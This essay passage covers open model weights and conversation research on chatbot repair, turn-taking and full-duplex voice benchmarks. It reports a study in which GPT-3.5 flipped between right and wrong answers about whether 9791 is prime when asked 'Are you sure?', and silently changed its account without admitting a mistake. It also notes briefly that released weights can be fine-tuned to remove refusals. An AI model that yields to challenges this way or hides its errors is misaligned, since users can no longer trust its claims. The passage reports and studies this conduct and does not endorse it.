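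The case against releasing the weights of a very capable model does not depend on anyone's sincerity. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users and fix faults. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this, and people with enough skill can train the model further until it no longer refuses to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Nobody can undo the release. The European Commission can order a company to recall a model from the market, but the order would not remove copies already downloaded. The AI Office also treats a serious security breach in which the weights of a systemic-risk model leak as an incident that the company must report, which suggests that releasing the same weights for free download is not harmless either.

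Open weights are both valuable for research and risky because a company cannot take them back from anyone, whether a scientist or a criminal. The risk depends on what the model can do, so the objection is much weaker for the small models that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse recommend than for the most capable ones.

The danger of misuse doesn't justify secrecy about data and methods either. A company could keep a dangerous model's weights private and still publish a list of its data sources. The companies that the paper criticises did the reverse, releasing the weights and hiding the data, so they can hardly use that danger as a defence.

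Some disclosures about data and methods carry risks, since a detailed training recipe could help someone build an equally dangerous model and a dataset may contain private or illegal material. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept private assessment of the worst material, but not as an excuse for the developer of a finished product to keep its data secret. The AI Act already provides for confidential disclosure through technical documentation that authorities can request. But Article 53 exempts open models from this duty, so a developer that releases only weights avoids even private scrutiny.

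### What scientists need developers to disclose

Open weights often sound almost worthless in this dispute. On the forum, Dingemanse called them "the most inscrutable component" of a model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) work out which scientific conclusions each kind of access can support, and they see more value in open weights.

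They describe three problems with closed models. First, the company can change the model at any time. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Second, users see the output of a whole product, which may include a hidden system prompt, filters and web search, so they cannot tell what the language model itself contributed. Third, a closed chatbot returns only text, but grammar tests like the one on GPT-2 need the model's probabilities. Asking a chatbot which sentence is correct tests a different skill.

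Weights solve the first two problems for the model itself, and much of the third:

| Aim of the research | Closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Find an answer that people can check, such as a proof | Enough | Enough |
| Measure or compare how models behave | Enough only in principle | Enough |
| Explain a model from its outputs | Enough only in principle | Enough |
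| Explain a model from its internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

Weights do not show whether the questions in a test were also in the training data. Dingemanse had told the forum about an audit that found parts of well-known language tests in public training collections, which nobody could have discovered if the collections had been secret. Researchers who want to trace a behaviour to its origin in the training text may also need the data, the training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as models that come with all of these. A linguist could compare the grammar of two Mistral models using only their weights and a set of newly written sentences, but would need a model like OLMo to find out whether ordinary exposure to Russian is enough to learn its case system.

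## What studies of conversation show about chatbots

A linguist could use OLMo's training data to help find out how much grammar a learner can pick up from text. The data would not show whether a chatbot can hold a conversation, because that takes skills that are mostly missing from written text. Dingemanse studied those skills long before he studied AI, and they are the starting point for his criticism of chatbots.

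### How people converse

Suppose Anna tells Ben that she ran into Marit yesterday. Ben says "mhm", and Anna continues without pausing, "and her brother's selling the boat." A door slams as she speaks, so Ben asks, "Who is?" Anna answers, "Her brother", and almost as she finishes, Ben asks how much he wants for it.

Ben's "mhm" is a response token, which shows Anna that he is following, and neither treats it as an attempt to take over. "Who is?" begins a repair, which Anna completes by answering. Ben's question about the price depends on turn-taking, because he has to judge when Anna will finish. In *The timing bottleneck*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) report that the gap between two speakers is typically between zero and a fifth of a second, and that around half of all turns begin in slight overlap with the one before. Someone who waited for silence before planning a reply would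 usually be late.

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, compared repair in 12 languages from eight families, including Dutch, Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They filmed families and friends chatting, often while eating or playing games, and searched 48.5 hours of conversation for every time a listener signalled trouble. They found 2,053 cases, or one every 1.4 minutes.

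In every language studied, people mainly used the same three methods to signal a problem, which made up 92% of cases on average. A listener can leave the problem open ("Huh?"), ask about one part of what was said ("Who?"), or offer a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). "Huh?" takes the listener the least effort, but the speaker then has to repeat everything, whereas a guess needs only a "yeah". People nevertheless tended to pick the most specific method they could. They used the open kind in an estimated 39% of cases when nothing interfered and 78% when there was noise. On average, the question and answer together were no longer than the utterance they repaired.

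Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that repair is a cooperative system that people share across cultures, even when their languages have very different grammars. The study covers only relaxed talk between people who know each other, so its rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes may not hold for a lecture or a typed exchange.

In *Beyond Single-Mindedness*, Dingemanse, Liesenfeld and colleagues (2023) later argued more broadly that interaction "co-constitutes cognition", meaning that thinking consists partly of what people do together. Repair is one of their examples. A listener who can ask "Who?" doesn't have to work out every possible meaning alone, which computer simulations suggest saves a lot of effort. Reasoning is another, since people may have developed it mainly to argue with others and justify themselves.

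These examples show that interaction helps people think, which is a weaker claim than saying it is part of thinking. Dingemanse and colleagues say they do not know whether any aspect of cognition can be fully understood from single minds, but they propose that the burden of proof should fall on those who say it can. They also think computer scientists will need a deep understanding of interaction to build artificial agents.

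### What chatbots might lack

Dingemanse applied this to chatbots in an essay with seven co-authors (Rasenberg, Amha and colleagues, 2023). *Reimagining language* compares how people talk to animals with how they talk to computers. People and animals share hardly any language but still respond to each other in turn. Rasenberg and colleagues see the opposite problem in language models, "a surplus of passable prose obscuring a lack of true interactivity".

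Saying that chatbots lack "true interactivity" could mean at least three things: that they mistime their turns, that they are bad at repair, or that they are not accountable participants, as a person is who can be asked to justify a statement and is expected to stand by it or take it back. Dingemanse's writing supports more than one of these readings. *The timing bottleneck* calls timing "the secret sauce" that can turn chat into conversation, and expresses the hope that it may one day make clunky bots fluid. The essay on animals and computers is about what people should do when fluent language no longer reliably indicates a social agent, and better timing would make that problem worse.

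### Timing

In 2023 voice assistants usually had to turn speech into text before processing it. Liesenfeld and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers, from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA, Rev AI and OpenAI, on conversations in English, Spanish, Dutch, French, Korean and Mandarin. They used about an hour of two-person conversation in each language and checked the output against careful human transcripts. Error rates were around 50%, compared with an often-cited 5% for human transcribers.

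None of the systems represented overlapping speech, so they lost up to 15% of what people said. They also tended to miss short words such as "mmhm", "oh" and "huh?". These omissions matter more than their number suggests, because an assistant that misses "huh?" has no signal that it should explain itself. To measure how the errors affected later processing, the researchers ran a simple program that labels utterances as questions, agreement and so on. For the common label types, the program's counts on the systems' transcripts differed from its counts on the human transcripts by an average of 28% to 47%, depending on the system.

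These results are now out of date. Even at the time, they could not show how much of the error was due to conversation, because the researchers did not test the same systems on speeches or read-aloud text. Besides recognising words, an assistant also had to speak at the right time.

Most systems waited for a silence before speaking, whereas people rely mainly on the words to tell when they can come in. In experiments that the psychologist J. P. de Ruiter describes, listeners who heard only the melody of speech could no longer tell where a new speaker might come in, while those who heard the words in a monotone mostly could. When de Ruiter and two colleagues at Tufts University gave a language model transcripts of conversations, it did far worse than people at this task, according to Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job of knowing when to chime in* (2024). The researchers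 attributed this to the model's training text, which contained little transcribed talk.

In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) analysed videos of museum visitors with a robot called Pepper in 2022, and of people at home in 2025 who talked to ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode while playing cards or reading the newspaper. The newer system gave much better answers, but in both settings people had to watch what they said to each other, because the machine might respond to any speech it picked up. It could even treat a response token like "uh huh" as a full turn.

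OpenAI replaced that system on 8 July 2026 (Bonifacic 2026, *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*). Its successor, GPT-Live, is full duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Uberti and Malkani, in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*, explain that in earlier systems a small separate model had to guess when the user had finished before the large model could start work. The system cut the user off if the guess came too early, and the conversation dragged if it came too late. GPT-Live doesn't use a separate model to detect when the user has finished.

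Researchers had already built other full-duplex models, which can be compared using a test called Full-Duplex-Bench. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report results for their own system and several others in *An LLM Is All You Need*, and *D2* (2026) adds another model. In the table, a good conversationalist would have a low figure in the second column, a high figure in the third and a short delay.

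| System | Spoke when the user only paused | Spoke when the user had finished | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime (OpenAI) | 1.0% | 100% | 1.47 s |
| Chen and colleagues' system | 17.0% | 99.7% | 0.44 s |
| Gemini Live 2.0 (Google) | 25.5% | 65.5% | 1.30 s |
| PersonaPlex | 58.4% | 99.2% | 0.07 s |
| Qwen3-Omni-D2 | 78.7% | 99.2% | 0.52 s |
| Moshi | 98.5% | 94.1% | 0.27 s |

Chatbots thus no longer have difficulty taking a turn, but they still have trouble staying silent when a speaker pauses mid-turn. Moshi and Qwen3-Omni-D2 respond quickly partly because they start talking at nearly every pause. GPT-Realtime rarely does this, but it takes about a second and a half to answer, which is slow by human standards. Chen and colleagues' system offers the best compromise between answering quickly and not interrupting, though a grader rated its answers after an interruption at 2.7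 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for GPT-Realtime.

The pauses in the second column are synthetic. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) used 30 hours of conversation between voice actors, ranging from casual chat to argument. When speakers changed smoothly, the next one began a median of 151 milliseconds before the current turn ended. None of 14 systems came close to this timing without many false alarms. The best system, which predicts turns but cannot converse, detected 85% of turn endings, with a median delay of 368 milliseconds, and mistook about 6% of pauses for endings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Live responded to 66% of endings and only 2% of pauses, but with a median delay of 1.2 seconds, some of it due to the network.

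Gemini's result is also hard to interpret because it was talking to a recording. The recorded speaker was answering someone else and could not react to Gemini, so the test measures whether a model notices a chance to speak, not whether it and a person can adapt to each other's timing. Results can also vary by language, as *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) found when comparing models' behavior in English and Japanese.

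Jiang and colleagues tested the commercial systems in June 2026, a month before GPT-Live came out. Most of the evidence for GPT-Live comes from OpenAI. In *Introducing GPT‑Live*, raters compared it with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes and judged turn-taking, interruptions and flow, among other things. *One model talks, another one thinks* reports that they preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7% of the time and that OpenAI published no comparison with competitors' voice models. But the older OpenAI system is the right comparison for the problems that Rudaz and colleagues recorded, and users evidently find the new one easier to talk to.

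Full-duplex models are also getting better at ignoring speech not meant for them. In a later version of Full-Duplex-Bench, an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o Realtime, responded to 91% of side conversations between the user and somebody else, while Chen and colleagues' system responded to 8%. Response tokens are still rare in some models. GPT-Realtime produced about one every two and a half minutes, while pairs of people in TurnBench produced more than four a minute between them. The recordings differ, so the comparison is rough.

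This progress weakens the claim that chatbots mistime their turns. They still fall short of people, but the faults of 2023 came from particular designs, and engineers have fixed several of them. The progress affects the other two readings much less, because a system can time its turns well and do little else well. On a test called InteractionBench, PersonaPlex and GPT-Realtime passed similar shares of the timing items (68% and 70%), but PersonaPlex completed only 18% of the spoken tasks, compared with 70% for GPT-Realtime.

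### Repair and accountability

People who evaluate chatbots often rate a whole conversation for fluency or humanness, or grade one reply at a time. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Interactive probes*, object that such ratings do not test particular abilities and rarely help developers see what to fix. They propose testing short sequences of actions instead, beginning with repair and tellings, in which one party recounts something to the other.

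The 2015 study suggests how a repair probe could work. A tester asks a chatbot to describe how two neighbours, Petra and Ilse, fell out over a hedge. If the tester then types "Huh?", the chatbot should repeat what it said, perhaps more simply. If the tester types "Who cut it?", a name is enough. If the tester types "Ilse cut it?", the chatbot should confirm or correct the guess. A chatbot that answered each of these with a new three-paragraph account would fail, even if the account was fluent and accurate, because people fit the size of the repair to the size of the problem. The tester could also tell the chatbot a story, leave out a name that the story needs, and see whether the chatbot asks for it. Unlike a fluency score, the result would show a developer which step went wrong.

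Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, tried something similar on GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT. They wrote that they had dropped a violin on a bottle "and it broke". The chatbot assumed, without asking, that the violin had broken. They then tried several alternative follow-ups to this reply. When they mentioned pieces of glass, the chatbot switched to the bottle without acknowledging its mistake. When they said outright that they had meant the bottle, it apologised and got the story right. When they wrote only that "the other thing" had broken, it apologised again but wrongly said that the bottle had been dropped.

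Pütz and Esposito conclude that the user does the repair, while the chatbot reuses the user's wording and is "only accidentally correct" when it succeeds. Their examples support the claim about repair well, since the chatbot never asked what the user meant in any of them. But calling its successes accidental goes too far. The chatbot identified the broken object correctly after every correction they report, and one mistake about which object fell does not show that the other answers were luck. They also tested an old model on a few invented cases and did not give the same sentences to people, some of whom would surely have expressed sympathy about the violin too.

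In another of Pütz and Esposito's examples, which concerns accountability, the chatbot wrongly said that 9791 was not a prime number. Asked whether it was sure, it apologised and said that the number was prime. Asked again, it apologised and went back to the wrong answer. A person who did this would lose credibility, because "Are you sure?" is a request to check or defend a claim, and the chatbot seems to have treated it as a hint to say the opposite. After more questions it settled on the right answer, and Pütz and Esposito could not talk it into errors on every topic. Newer models are much better at arithmetic, so the mistake itself means little today, but a probe could test whether they stick to a correct answer when challenged.

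Yet Pütz and Esposito think that chatbots do take part in communication. They follow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom communication succeeds when the receiver finds meaning in a message, whether or not the sender had a thought in mind. On this view, a chatbot is a real partner even though it does not understand. Someone who ties participation to accountability would say that it only looks like a partner, because no one in the conversation answers for what it says. Testing chatbots could not settle this, since the two sides could agree on everything a chatbot does and still disagree about what counts as a participant.

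*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) gives the criticism of chatbots' repair broader support, citing several studies in which chatbots mostly skipped the small moves people use to check that they understand each other. The paper argues that chatbots need not make these moves the way people do, but that misunderstandings can go unnoticed when chatbots leave them out. It links the problem to training, in which a model learns from other people's conversations, like an eavesdropper, and never has to make itself understood.

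Instruction tuning trains a model to answer, but a rater who compares two finished responses may well prefer a confident guess to a clarifying question. If so, developers could train chatbots to ask more often, and poor repair, like poor timing, would be fixable. Outsiders can seldom check this because most companies keep their tuning data secret.

In *Developing Interactional Competence in the Era of ChatGPT* (2026), Waring asked whether ChatGPT is a useful partner for learners of English who want to get better at conversation. Waring compared 30 conversations between learners and ChatGPT with 30 between learners and proficient speakers, each of which began from a single prompt. ChatGPT excelled in some respects and failed in others. Waring considers it useful enough to suggest ways for teachers to use it, and notes that earlier studies, mostly of learners' own impressions, found that practising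 with AI made learners more willing to speak.

### Whether typed chat should be judged by the norms of speech

Most of the evidence on human conversation comes from speech, but many people type to chatbots. Typed chat arguably has its own norms. Turns don't overlap, a message is finished when the user sends it, and a chatbot that interjected "mhm" while someone typed would be a nuisance. Some complaints about chatbots amount to saying that they are not people. Norwegian SciTech News' *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people* (2025), for example, reports that language models have trouble imitating the small talk that opens a conversation and the "alright, then" that closes it, but a user who wants a recipe needs neither.

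The objection is right about timing and response tokens. It is less convincing about repair, because "it broke" is as ambiguous on a screen as it is aloud. Still, *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that people typing to each other on that forum often start repairs and often fail to complete them. But a public forum is a low standard for a chatbot, because anyone there can leave a question unanswered, while a chatbot always replies.

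Typing also changes how much effort a repair takes. Saying "Who?" takes a fraction of a second, but when a chatbot asks a question, the user has to read it, type an answer and wait again. If the chatbot guesses instead, the user can see what it assumed and correct it, or edit the original message, as Pütz and Esposito did, which is impossible in speech. For a simple question, guessing may therefore be more cooperative because it reduces the effort shared by both sides, which is also why people prefer "Who?" to "Huh?" in speech. Guessing stops being cooperative when the user cannot see the guess, as when a chatbot summarises a long document after misunderstanding what the user wanted from it, or when the chatbot acts on the guess by sending an email or deleting a file.
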